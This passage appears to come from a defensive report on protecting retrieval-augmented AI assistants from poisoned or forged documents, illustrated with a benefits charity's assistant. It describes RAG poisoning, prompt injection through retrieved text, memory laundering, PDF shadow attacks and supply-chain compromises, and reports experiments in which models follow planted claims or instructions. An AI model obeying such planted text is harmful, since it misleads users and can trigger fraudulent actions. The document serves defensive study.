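The exponent α controls how much trust counts. When α is 0, trust has no effect. Patil's main test used an α of 1. Signatures stop an outsider from claiming a high trust tier.

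Here is how the charity's search might rank chunks for two questions, with invented similarities and α = 1:

| Question | Chunk | Similarity | τ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can a carer earn? | Department's signed page (£200) | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.656 |
| | Forged unsigned notice (£900) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| When does the local office close on Fridays? | Department's signed page on changing your address | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.240 |
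| | False unsigned note (6 pm) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| | Volunteer's unsigned note (4 pm) | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 |

The method works well for the first question. The forged notice is a closer match, but the department's page scores nearly seven times as much. An unsigned chunk can score at most 0.1, so any official chunk with a similarity above 0.125 will outrank it.

This is also why the method fails on the second question, which no signed document answers. The irrelevant page about changing your address ranks first. If the charity has five such pages, they fill the prompt and leave no room for the volunteer's note. The charity could remove the address page by discarding chunks with a similarity below 0.5 before ranking. But the false note would then rank above the true one, because both have the same trust value and the false note matches the question more closely.

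Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, ran into both problems with Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company builds. Aegis sets trust by the channel that an entry came through, not by signatures, and adds it to similarity instead of multiplying. If *w*ₛ is the weight on similarity and *w*ₜ the weight on trust, an untrusted entry (trust 0) beats an internal one (trust 0.7) when its advantage in similarity is greater than:

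0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the default weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin was 0.175. Karunanidhi planted false entries worded like the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. This was larger than the margin, so the trust weighting made almost no difference. The attack cut the assistant's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0% without the weighting, and accuracy under attack was 31.7% with it.

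Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then tested the new weights with no attack, on a memory where the true answers had come through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The search returned no entry containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. The model usually declined to answer and seldom made something up.

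Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would have worked in this setting, because any weight large enough to hold back a well-worded falsehood also shuts out honest untrusted text.

In two other tests, trust ranking removed few false documents. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) ranked 120 health documents, ten of them false, by similarity multiplied by trust, and tried ten questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 of the 50 places to 14), and it rose for two questions. They suggest that the ranking sometimes pushes out harmless documents with low trust values, leaving room for a false one.

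Their system re-ranked only the 15 most similar documents for each question. An attacker who plants 15 close matches can therefore keep every signed document out of the re-ranking, however low the trust value is.

Mohanty and colleagues scored retrieved chunks by a weighted sum of trust (45%), agreement with the other retrieved chunks (35%) and similarity (20%). They gave the planted texts a trust value of 0.1, because their source label marked them as poisoned, and gave ordinary passages 0.5. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since an operator who could label poison on arrival would have little need for the defence.

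Even with this advantage, the ranking didn't help once the attacker had evaded an earlier filter by formatting the documents differently. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The trust score applied only to the five chunks already retrieved, so it couldn't promote genuine passages that the planted ones had displaced.

### Coverage against safety

Another option is to search the signed documents first and turn to unsigned ones only if the signed ones don't cover the question. Suppose the charity's assistant receives 1,000 questions. Signed documents answer 700 of them, and only unsigned text answers the other 300. Ideally, the three policies would compare like this:

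| Policy | Questions it can answer | Questions an outsider can poison |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything together | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Search signed documents only | 700 | 0 |
| Search signed documents first, then unsigned | 1,000 | 300 |

The third policy looks like the best compromise, but the software has to detect when the signed documents don't contain the answer. It could test whether the best-matching signed chunk is similar enough to the question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how well a similarity threshold works for a different purpose, deciding when their assistant should decline to answer. It caught 88% of questions on subjects outside the collection, but only 28% of questions on subjects that the collection covered without giving the answer.

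The charity's assistant would therefore usually detect that no signed page mentions office hours, but it would often miss that the signed guidance on carers' earnings leaves out the exemption a carer asked about. In that case it would use only the signed pages, and the carer might get no answer even though a volunteer's note had one.

The opposite mistake, rejecting an answerable question, is more dangerous because it sends the question to the unsigned text, which could include a forged notice. The threshold rejected about 9% of the questions that the collection could answer. At that rate, about 63 of the charity's 700 well-covered questions would go to the unsigned text unnecessarily.

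Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places in the prompt untrusted text can take, but hasn't built this. With a limit of one place in five, an attacker couldn't fill the prompt and the search could still return a useful unsigned note. Some risk would remain, since PoisonedRAG's attack succeeded about half the time with one planted text among four genuine ones.

The charity could also apply content filters only to unsigned text, so that they wouldn't wrongly remove signed pages. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing too many of the question's words. A lenient setting removed every planted document that copied the whole question. An operator would need stricter settings to catch partial copies, and those could sharply reduce the quality of ordinary searches.

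The rule can also depend on the subject. RAGShield requires a trust value of at least 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for questions about procedures. This suits the charity, because a wrong closing time wastes someone's journey, whereas a wrong earnings limit can make a carer lose the benefit. The subjects where mistakes do the most harm also tend to have few official publishers, so the charity would not need many publishers to start signing.

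Until they do, Patil proposes partial credit for weaker checks. A document can have a trust value of up to 0.5 if the operator has checked its web address over an encrypted connection, 0.6 if the operator has also stored its hash, and 0.8 if several official sources support it. Patil designed these levels but didn't implement them.

The second level seems too generous. Storing the hash of the department's unsigned page would raise the page's limit from 0.5 to 0.6, just enough for a financial question, even though the hash can't reveal a change an attacker made on the department's website before the charity loaded the page.

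## What can be wrong when every signature is valid?

An editor at the department who has permission to publish can change the carers' earnings limit from £200 to £900, and the department's software will sign the page. The hash will match, the version number will be higher than the last one, and the page will be on the signed list of current documents, so the charity's loader will accept it.

In the second version of RAGShield, Patil proves that signature checks alone do nothing against such an insider. The check accepts every validly signed document, and all the insider's documents are validly signed. The knowledge base therefore ends up with the same contents as it would have had without the check, and:

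insider's success rate with the check = insider's success rate without it

The first version's test had shown the same thing. The proof applies to a check that only verifies that a signature is valid. If the charity also limits each key to certain subjects, an insider at the tax authority can still change the tax rates but not the benefit rates.

A stolen key can be worse than a dishonest editor, because the thief can sign pages on another computer, which leaves no trace in the department's logs. The thief can also put any date in the signed record, so the charity can't trust a page just because it is dated before the theft. It needs separate evidence that the page existed before then, such as its own record of when it loaded the page.

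Even the suspected theft of a signing certificate is disruptive. In March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a popular software library for sending web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered OpenAI's software, but the company still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac apps, and everyone using those apps had to update them. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said a thief with the old certificate could have made malicious code look like the company's own.

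OpenAI's build system automatically fetched the newest version of Axios, according to the developer newsletter Adventures in Nodeland. The record of that version's origin was valid because the version came from the usual publisher's account.

### Malicious software with genuine signatures

In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into updates for SolarWinds' Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the attackers inserted a malicious version of one component into SolarWinds' production process. The component was then signed with SolarWinds' own certificate.

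Microsoft concluded that the attackers probably inserted the code before the final stages of the build, which include signing. It also found evidence that they had been practising since October 2019 by adding empty pieces of code.

FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack, described it in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds had signed several malicious updates between March and May 2020 and posted them on its own website, so a customer who checked the signature on every update would still have installed the backdoor. One file's signature was dated 24 March, nearly nine months before FireEye published its findings on 13 December.

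A more recent attack defeated a more detailed kind of record. TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries on npm, the main public registry for such code. When TanStack releases a package, an automated process on GitHub builds it, and a signed attestation records which process built it and from which source code. The attack had three steps:

1. TanStack had an automatic check that ran code proposed by outsiders with some of the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and the check ran the malicious code in it.
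2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of components that the release process would later reuse.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code searched the computer's memory for the temporary token that proved the process's identity, and used the token to publish packages.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The malicious versions stole credentials, which helped the attack spread to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, a software company, says the attack hit it the same day.

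Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (2026), the project that defines those levels, replied that the attestations were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, at which a hosted service builds the package and signs a record of its origin. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the signing credentials. A service that met those requirements would have blocked this attack.

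The correction is fair, but a customer would have learned little by inspecting the attestations. They accurately named TanStack's repository and its usual release process, so even a check for the expected builder would have passed. One clue outside the attestations was that both release runs had failed because a test caught a problem, though the malicious code had already published the packages. According to SLSA, an alert on packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

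A department's publishing system could fail in the same way. Suppose an attacker compromises the add-on it uses to format tables, so that the add-on changes £200 to £900 after an official approves the page but before the server signs it. Every field in the signed record would be accurate, including the department's name, the version and the time.

### Honest errors and quoted instructions

A signed page can also be wrong by accident. Suppose the department raises the limit from £200 to £210 and someone types £120. Signing can make the error harder to correct. If the charity ranks signed pages above unsigned ones, the £120 page will outrank a volunteer's note pointing out the mistake. Karunanidhi stresses that text from a trusted channel can be wrong and text from an untrusted one accurate. The charity's staff therefore need a way to suspend a signed page while they ask the department about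 it. The signature is still evidence of what the department published, which could help a carer later accused of breaking the rules.

A signed document can also be accurate and still contain an attacker's words. The department might publish a warning about fraudulent emails aimed at AI assistants and quote an instruction from one such email. A court ruling on hidden text may quote that text, and a security advisory may reproduce part of an attack. The publisher is right to include these quotations, and a person reading the page can see that they are quotations.

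The assistant may not see that the department is quoting a scammer, because it reads the page in chunks. If the splitter splits the department's warning just before the quotation, one chunk will contain the scammer's instruction without the sentence introducing it. That chunk will pass a Merkle proof because it is part of the signed page.

Quotation can also raise a text's apparent authority. RAGShield gives the Federal Register a much higher trust value than comments from the public. But the Register's notices of new rules often discuss public comments and sometimes quote them, so a quoted comment would receive the notice's trust value.

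Publishers could reduce the problem by marking quoted material in the signed text, so that a loader could either keep each quotation with its introduction or omit the quotation. Either way, the charity shouldn't let a document's signature authorise an action. Whether the assistant may send a message or change a carer's record should depend on the user's permissions, which ordinary code can enforce.

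### An assistant that signs its own summaries

Suppose a small website falsely says that a charity's helpline for carers has a new number. The charity's assistant reads the page while answering a question, then saves a signed note giving that number. The next day, the software checks the note and finds the assistant's valid signature. The signature correctly shows that the note was written by the assistant, a trusted source, but the false number came from a stranger's unsigned web page.

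*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) analyses this kind of failure in two stages. First, the assistant reads an outside text, *o*, and a memory-writing program *C* turns it into a memory:

*m* = *C*(*o*)

Later, during another task, the assistant retrieves *m* and uses it to justify an action, such as a payment. By then *m* may look like the user's own preference or a confirmed procedure, although it deserves no more authority than *o*. The rewriting may also have removed any wording that a filter would recognise as an injection.

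According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a summary may drop the source of a claim, present the claim as an established fact, or apply it more widely than the original did. For example, "A website says the number for carers has changed" can become "the department's number has changed". Nobody can later recover the source from the note's wording, which is another reason to record it when the assistant writes the note.

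Turning off the memory feature doesn't remove the risk. When an AI agent runs out of room for a long conversation, it replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested attacks through these summaries on released coding agents, and followed them until the agents took real actions as a result. A memory feature can be selective about what it saves, but compaction has to process the whole session, including any hostile page the agent has read.

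One remedy is to give a summary no more trust than its least trusted source. Patil's first version of RAGShield applies this rule to the combined text in the prompt, and it works equally well for a summary *s* of the texts *o*₁ to *o*ₙ:

trust(*s*) ≤ min( trust(*o*₁), …, trust(*o*ₙ) )

If the assistant summarises five official pages with a trust value of 0.8 and one support ticket with a value of 0.3, the summary gets at most 0.3. This is safe, but one ticket lowers the trust in everything the official pages contributed. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* instead tracks the sources of each claim, so a sentence based only on official pages can keep their value, provided each claim is linked to the right source.

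*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) considers three ways an attacker might still raise trust in a false claim. The attacker could get the assistant to summarise it, get a trusted tool to repeat it, or post it in many places so that it seems well supported. In the paper's design, summaries stay untrusted if their source was, and so does the output of any tool that received untrusted input. Repetition by untrusted sources does not raise trust. An untrusted memory can support an action with serious consequences only if at least two independent trusted parties endorse the memory, or the user approves that particular action.

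These guarantees depend on the software labelling each channel correctly. They also wouldn't stop an insider at the department from sending a false page through a trusted channel.

### The signed bytes and the extracted text

People can add to a signed PDF without invalidating the signature. The signature covers a fixed range of bytes, and later additions, such as a comment or a second signature, go at the end of the file, outside that range. PDF viewers have to distinguish harmless additions from those that should trigger a warning.

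Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, found that some additions to a signed PDF changed what the reader saw, even though PDF applications treated them as harmless. The attacker prepares a document with hidden content, gets someone to sign it, then adds an update that reveals the hidden content and sends the file to the victim. The researchers tested 29 PDF applications and found 16 vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. They reported the flaws to the companies, so current versions may behave differently.

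They describe three types of attack:

- In a "hide" attack, a picture covers the real text until the signer has signed. The update then makes the picture disappear.
- In a "replace" attack, the update changes how existing content looks. In one example, it redefines the font so that the digits of one bank account number appear as those of another.
- In a "hide-and-replace" attack, the file contains two versions of the content, and the update changes which one the viewer displays.

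These attacks work differently on a RAG system, because most loaders extract the stored text and ignore how the page looks. In a hide attack, the covered text is in the file from the start and can be found by searching the document, so a loader may extract it even if the attacker doesn't change the file after signing. An attacker who helped design the department's leaflet could put a picture of "£200" over the text "£900". The official would see £200 and sign, while the charity's assistant might read £900.

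The font attack has the opposite effect. Copying the altered account number gives the original digits, so a loader would probably extract those digits too. An employee who compared the assistant's answer with the displayed page would see two different numbers and might blame the model.

The attacker needs a chance to prepare the file, which is plausible. Mainka and colleagues note that employees often draft documents for someone more senior to sign, and that online services sign files that customers upload.

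An operator can block the second step by checking the signature, discarding everything after the signed bytes and extracting text only from what remains. PDF viewers can't reject all later additions, because the PDF standard allows comments and further signatures. A RAG system seldom needs either, so it can be stricter. This doesn't remove anything hidden before signing. To catch that, the publisher can check the file with a tool such as the researchers' PDF-Detector before signing, or sign a plain-text version that people have read.

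### Checking the figures themselves

If the signature is valid and the loader has extracted the right text, a false figure can still be caught by checking the figure itself. RAGShield's first version tried to do this with embeddings. Patil claimed that its third layer could catch an insider who changed a US tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500, because the edit would shift the document's embedding away from those of genuine documents.

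Patil's second version shows that this shift is tiny. After a deduction was changed by $50,000, the embeddings of the original and altered passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so their directions differed by about 1.1°. Across 100 passages from the US tax authority, the IRS, the average similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.9996.

The first version's settings would have missed such an edit. It flagged a new document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an official one was between 0.55 and 0.92, so a near-copy at 0.9998 would have been too similar to flag. A separate check counted any existing document with a similarity of at least 0.75 as support for the new one, so the genuine page would have counted as support for the forged copy. The first version's perfect score against insiders who added documents probably reflects how Patil wrote the attack documents,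 and doesn't show that the method can detect altered figures.

The second version compares the figures directly, in three steps. First, a program finds each amount and works out what it refers to, producing a record such as "standard deduction, single person, 2025: $15,000". A tax form may name the deduction in a heading and give the amount several lines later, so the program looks before and after each amount.

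Next, the software adds the record to a registry of the value each source gives for that figure. When a user asks a question, it checks the retrieved passages against the registry. If a passage disagrees with the value most sources give, the software replaces the passage with a trusted one containing that value.

The system also keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change. The charity would expect a new benefit rate in April, but a member of staff would review one that arrived in August.

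Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from IRS publications, with 430 attacks that altered figures or the years they applied to. The system caught all 430, while a defence that used only embeddings missed 81.6%. In a second test on 1,012 invented passages, comparing figures caught all 100 attacks without using embeddings or the calendar. Embeddings alone missed 79.

The IRS passages contained 199 distinct figures, and Patil attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two places and so could be compared. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how well the system would protect the other 113.

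The two places may also be two sections of the same publication. An insider who could edit the whole publication could change the figure in both, and the comparison would not reveal the change. In another test, with three sources for each figure, the system detected 83.3% of attacks when one source was already false, but only 45.8% when all three were. With two false sources it raised slightly more alarms, but it may have been flagging the correct figure.

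Attackers who knew the method had more success. Patil tried seven ways of disguising a false figure:

| How the attacker disguised the figure | Tests | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that look like ordinary digits | 24 | 0 |
| An increase from an earlier amount | 24 | 0 |
| Split across sentences | 24 | 0 |
| A footnote overriding the main text | 24 | 0 |
| Written out in words | 3 | 3 |
| A percentage of last year's amount | 16 | 16 |
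| An abbreviation, such as $15.5K | 24 | 24 |

Overall, detection fell to 69.1%. Even that figure overstates the protection, because it averages ways of writing the number that always evaded detection with others that never did. An attacker who had seen the table would write "$15.5K" every time. Patil points out that a model may also struggle with unusual formats, which would make the attack less useful. That is plausible when the amount is written as a percentage of last year's, but a current model would have no trouble with "$15.5K" or a number in words.

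All 43 misses happened because the program didn't recognise the figure. Whenever it recognised one, the comparison caught the change. Patil suggests using a language model, which could probably recognise more formats, though an attacker might then try to mislead that model too.

Other parts of the evaluation are weak. Patil extended the program's rules after studying 1,312 amounts the program had missed in the same IRS publications, so its final 99.8% success rate at identifying amounts may not carry over to new documents. The test for false alarms used 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the system had nothing to flag and raised no alarms. The test with a language model used eight questions and a very small model, TinyLlama, which gave the false figure every time without the defence and the right figure on seven of the eight questions with it.

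The method also checks only figures, so it can't detect an insider deleting an exemption or changing "must" to "may". But where it works, it catches wrong figures whether they came from an insider or a typing error, which signing can't do.

### What signing adds against an insider

Defenders of signing argue that it reduces the number of people who could have planted a false document and makes the source easier to trace. They don't claim that it makes documents true. Without signatures, the false £900 page might have come from anyone who could post on a website the charity loads, edit its wiki or break into a server. If the page has the department's valid signature, whoever planted it must have had access to the department's key or to the system that uses it. SLSA similarly argues that even Level 2 attestations are useful, because an outsider can't produce one that names a project they don't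 control.

Patil's first version expresses this benefit as a formula. If content checks catch an insider's document with probability *D*, and investigators can trace one that gets through with probability *F*, then:

overall defence = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *F*

With *D* at 0.7 and *F* at 0.5, the result is 0.85, but this figure combines prevention with tracing. Of every 100 false documents, the checks would stop 70 before any carer saw them, and investigators would trace another 15, perhaps after some carers had already lost their benefit. Patil also assumes that *F* is about zero without signatures, which is too low for an organisation with decent access logs. The prospect of being caught may deter some insiders but matters less to a foreign intelligence service.

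Tracing a signature to its source can also fail to identify the attacker. TanStack's attestations led accurately to its own release process, whose maintainers were victims. Investigators learned from the attestations where to look, but they needed other evidence to establish how the attacker got in. A department's signature would be more useful if the record also named the official who approved the page.

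Requiring several signatures makes an insider's job harder, provided that every one of them is compulsory or a minimum number is. Suppose three officials have keys, and each key has a 2% chance of being misused in a year, independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance of a forged page being possible |
|---|---|
| One official holds the only key | 2% |
| Any one of the three can sign | 5.9% |
| Any two of the three must sign | 0.12% |

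Letting more people sign alone nearly triples the risk, while requiring two signatures cuts it to about a seventeenth. The two-signature rule also helps catch honest mistakes if the second official actually reads the page.

In practice the keys won't be fully independent. If all three officials approve pages on the same publishing system, a compromised add-on could show them £200 and send £900 to be signed. Extra signatures wouldn't have protected SolarWinds' customers if every signer had approved the same compromised build. SLSA describes a stronger check for software, in which outside organisations rebuild the program from the same source code on their own computers. A malicious file from the original build system would then differ from theirs. For a benefits page, the second official could compare the final text with the regulations on a separate computer and sign it there.

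Separation of duties means dividing the work so that nobody can do all of it alone. The person who edits a page shouldn't be able to approve it, and the publishing system shouldn't have direct access to the signing key. SLSA's rules for source code follow the same idea, with a signed record of who changed the code and whether the required reviews took place. The charity could require a similar record for pages about benefit rates. Somebody still has to run the system that enforces these rules, and SLSA notes that one route to Level 3 on GitHub shifts trust from individual developers to whoever controls a shared release process.

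Cross-checking works best when the sources have different owners. Patil suggests a registry shared between agencies, since the IRS and the Social Security Administration both publish some of the same figures. An insider would then have to change both agencies' pages, or find a figure that only one of them publishes. The charity could compare the department's page on carers with the regulations and the annual table of benefit rates. If these sources disagree, software can't always tell which is right, so the assistant should withhold the figure until someone has asked the department.

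## Does a model treat signed and unsigned text differently?

Ordinary software checks a signature before the model runs, and the model receives only the text that the software puts in the prompt. The model has no access to the department's key and can't repeat the check. If the software doesn't mark in the prompt which pages passed, a verified page giving the £200 limit and a stranger's page giving £900 can look equally official.

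The charity's engineers could put a label above each chunk, such as "Source: the department. Signature verified." The label helps only if outsiders can't imitate it and the model gives it weight. An attacker can type the same words at the top of the £900 page, but software can mostly prevent such imitation if it writes every label itself and removes anything in a chunk that resembles one. It could also put a random code in the genuine labels and change it with every question, so that someone writing a document in advance couldn't guess it. Experiments are needed to measure how much weight models give to labels.

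### Whether models heed source labels

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each question was about an invented person, building or other subject, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Two tables in the prompt disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each answer, then named a source for each table and measured the change.

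Every model gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Eleven of the 13 favoured government bodies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, and government came top overall. The government bodies in the test were invented too, so they gained weight from their names alone. This suggests that a label naming the department would help an honest publisher, but a forger could add the same label just as easily.

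Repetition could also override the preference. When the prompt contained the same table twice, both times from the same social media user, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. The second copy shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, while naming two users above a single copy shifted them by only 6. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Five unsigned copies of the £900 figure might therefore outweigh one page labelled as the department's.

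Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, examined models' actions instead of their answers. In each of 450 tasks, a model had to choose a tool and fill in details such as the recipient of an email. The researchers compared two versions of the prompt that differed only in whether one added statement was marked as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. Both versions included a policy on which sources could determine the action.

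When the statement pointed to a wrong action, changing the marker changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases. When the statement supported the right action, the figure was 1.7%. The error rates across five open-weight models show how much the marker helped:

| Statement added to the prompt | Wrong actions |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| A misleading statement marked trusted | 12.2% |
| The same statement marked untrusted | 9.5% |

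The untrusted marker removed about half of the extra errors, but the benefit varied a good deal between models. The error rate fell from 14.7% to 7.4% with Llama-3.3-70B and only from 6.3% to 6.0% with Qwen3-30B.

When misleading statements were marked untrusted, stating the policy also reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral improved most, from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't improve at all. The policy reduced errors from statements marked trusted too, so it may have made the models more cautious in general without greatly increasing the marker's effect.

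A low-trust label may offer the least protection when the prompt contains no better source. In one task, a user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an old note listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old note, it chose two again. The charity's assistant would be in a similar position if a carer asked about something that no signed page covered.

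These models are weaker than today's best, which may follow labels more reliably. The tests also deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the rates don't show how often ordinary systems go wrong.

### When a signature makes a false claim more convincing

A model can give a signature too much weight. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked AI agents to choose between two software packages. The attacker published one of them under its own name, with a description that contained no instructions but falsely stated that the other package was no longer maintained.

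Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. When that package carried a valid signature, the agent still chose it in 69. In 36 of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature was genuine, but it showed only who had published the package and gave no evidence about the rival.

Louck and colleagues call the missing property "standing", meaning that a publisher is entitled to make claims about a particular subject. A supplier has standing to describe its own product but not to announce that a competitor has closed. A small advice website could sign a page about carers' earnings without authority over the earnings limit. The charity's software should therefore check that a page's signing key is trusted for the page's subject before it adds the word "verified".

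The researchers also tried several labels on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared them with deleting the false sentence:

| What the software did | Attacks that worked, out of 72 | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed each description to its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
| Added a general warning that descriptions were unverified | 51 | 9.3% |
| Marked the suspect sentence and told the model not to decide by it | 3 | 2.8% |
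| Deleted the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

With attribution alone, the model often correctly repeated who had made the claim, then reasoned as if the claim were true. The marked sentence caused a different mistake in one reply, which treated the software's note as an official warning about the honest package. The label had therefore given the attacker's claim some of the platform's authority.

Newer models didn't consistently do better. In a version where the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

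### Signed segments inside the prompt

Some researchers have tried to mark authority inside the prompt in a way that attackers can't copy. Suo's *Signed-Prompt* (2024) replaces the commands an application allows with character strings that hardly ever occur in ordinary writing. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) explains that the system carries out the replaced commands and ignores the ordinary wording. If the charity replaced "send payment" in this way, the plain phrase in a support ticket would have no effect. The method resisted injection in Suo's tests with GPT-4. Despite its name, it works more like a password than a digital signature, because anyone who learned the string could use it.

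*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses cryptographic signatures. Software wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of markers that record whether the text is an instruction or data, how far to trust it, its source and when it was wrapped. An Ed25519 signature covers the text and these details. A gateway program checks every signature before the prompt goes to the model, and extra instructions tell the model to obey only trusted parts.

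Peh tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews, some of which ended with a fake system command to give a score of 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts. With fences and the extra instructions, it succeeded in none of another 300 attempts.

The drop is striking, but it doesn't show that the signatures worked. Peh changed the instructions and the fencing together, and never tested the same instructions with unsigned fences. The models may have just followed a clear warning to ignore orders in reviews. Peh tested the signatures separately with one forged fence, which the gateway rejected. Neither experiment used instructions planted in retrieved documents.

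The design also has two weaknesses for a RAG system. The gateway rejects the whole prompt if any fence fails the check, so a stranger could put a fake fence in a support ticket and block every answer that used the ticket. The instructions in the test also tell the model to obey trusted segments without limiting this to those marked as instructions. If the charity marked the department's pages as trusted, the model might treat a scammer's order quoted in one of them as a trusted instruction.

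Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend the idea to systems where several AI agents pass work to one another. Each prompt carries a verifiable record of its origin, and a chain of hashes reveals changes to the material around it. They report detecting every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. In OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", the operator's instructions outrank text in a web page. A related method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate parts of a fixed format and trains the model to follow only the instructions. According to the 2025 survey, StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks on Llama and Mistral models to below 2%.

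Handwritten attacks are a fairly easy test. Peh points out that researchers have overcome trained priorities with text that a program generates for that purpose. Current models also still follow some planted instructions, as the rates given earlier show.

Teaching a model to rank instructions also does little to stop it repeating false statements. A forged notice that the earnings limit is now £900 doesn't tell the model to do anything, so the model can follow every priority it has learned and still repeat the figure. A RAG system also needs to rank claims. Schuster and colleagues tried something close to this by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to keep its source preferences when a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. It made the model apply its existing preferences more consistently, but didn't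 give it a way to check who wrote a page.

### Labels that ordinary code enforces

A more reliable approach is to keep the labels outside the prompt and let ordinary code act on them. The model can still propose any action, but the code checks where the action's details came from before carrying it out.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL adapts older methods for tracking how data moves through a program. It uses one language model to plan the task from the user's request and a second, tightly restricted model to handle untrusted material. Code records the source of each value and checks it against a policy before any tool runs.

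The trust rule described earlier for summaries works for actions too. If an action uses the values *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the code allows it when:

min( trust(*a*₁), …, trust(*a*ₙ) ) ≥ trust required for the action

Suppose the charity has a hardship fund, and its caseworkers can ask the assistant to make payments. A caseworker types, "Pay Sam Hughes the hardship grant." The assistant finds a signed policy page that sets the grant at £150, and an unsigned email containing a request to send the payment to a new bank account. The charity gives trusted sources a value of 1 and untrusted sources a value of 0, and requires a value of 1 for payments.

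| Detail of the payment | Source | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient: Sam Hughes | Caseworker's request | 1 |
| Amount: £150 | Signed policy page | 1 |
| Bank account | Unsigned email | 0 |
| Whole payment | All three | 0 |

The code blocks the payment or prompts the caseworker to confirm the account, without needing to assess whether the email looks convincing. If the assistant had used the account in the charity's own records, every value would be 1 and the payment would go through.

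Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to send £5,000 to an attacker. Even if the model obeys, the amount and the account both have a trust value of 0, so the code blocks the payment. This enforcement goes further than signing, which only stops the attacker from passing the email off as official policy.

An email can also influence an action without supplying any of its details. Suppose the caseworker asks only for a summary of the file, but the email tells the assistant to pay the grant at once. The model might propose paying £150 to the account on record, using only values from trusted sources. CaMeL deals with this by planning the steps from the caseworker's request, which didn't mention a payment.

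Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Agentic AI Defense*. Once untrusted decoded text has entered a task, their system blocks sensitive actions unless an authorised procedure clears them. They tested it by hiding instructions in the logo of an email signature, where the text became readable only when a tool decoded the image. Without a defence, every attack leaked data. A keyword scanner let 62.5% of attacks through, and the new system let through none.

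Their software signs the trust labels with HMAC codes so that an agent can't change "untrusted" to "trusted" while passing text along. It also keeps its own record of what each task has read, because a compromised agent could otherwise present a genuine label from different text. The strict version completed 67% of legitimate tasks, and an audited procedure for marking text as trusted raised this to 100%.

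The code must also check that nothing changes after approval. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant identified by a nickname, which a later program replaces with a bank account number. If an attacker controls that program, it can insert the wrong account and sign the result with a valid key. The paper's system therefore also requires a signed entry from a trusted directory showing that the nickname and account belong together.

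### Legitimate requests that the code refuses

If Sam Hughes really had changed banks, a genuine email saying so would have the same trust value as the attacker's, and the code would stop that payment too. Whether a system is usable depends largely on how often it blocks legitimate payments like this.

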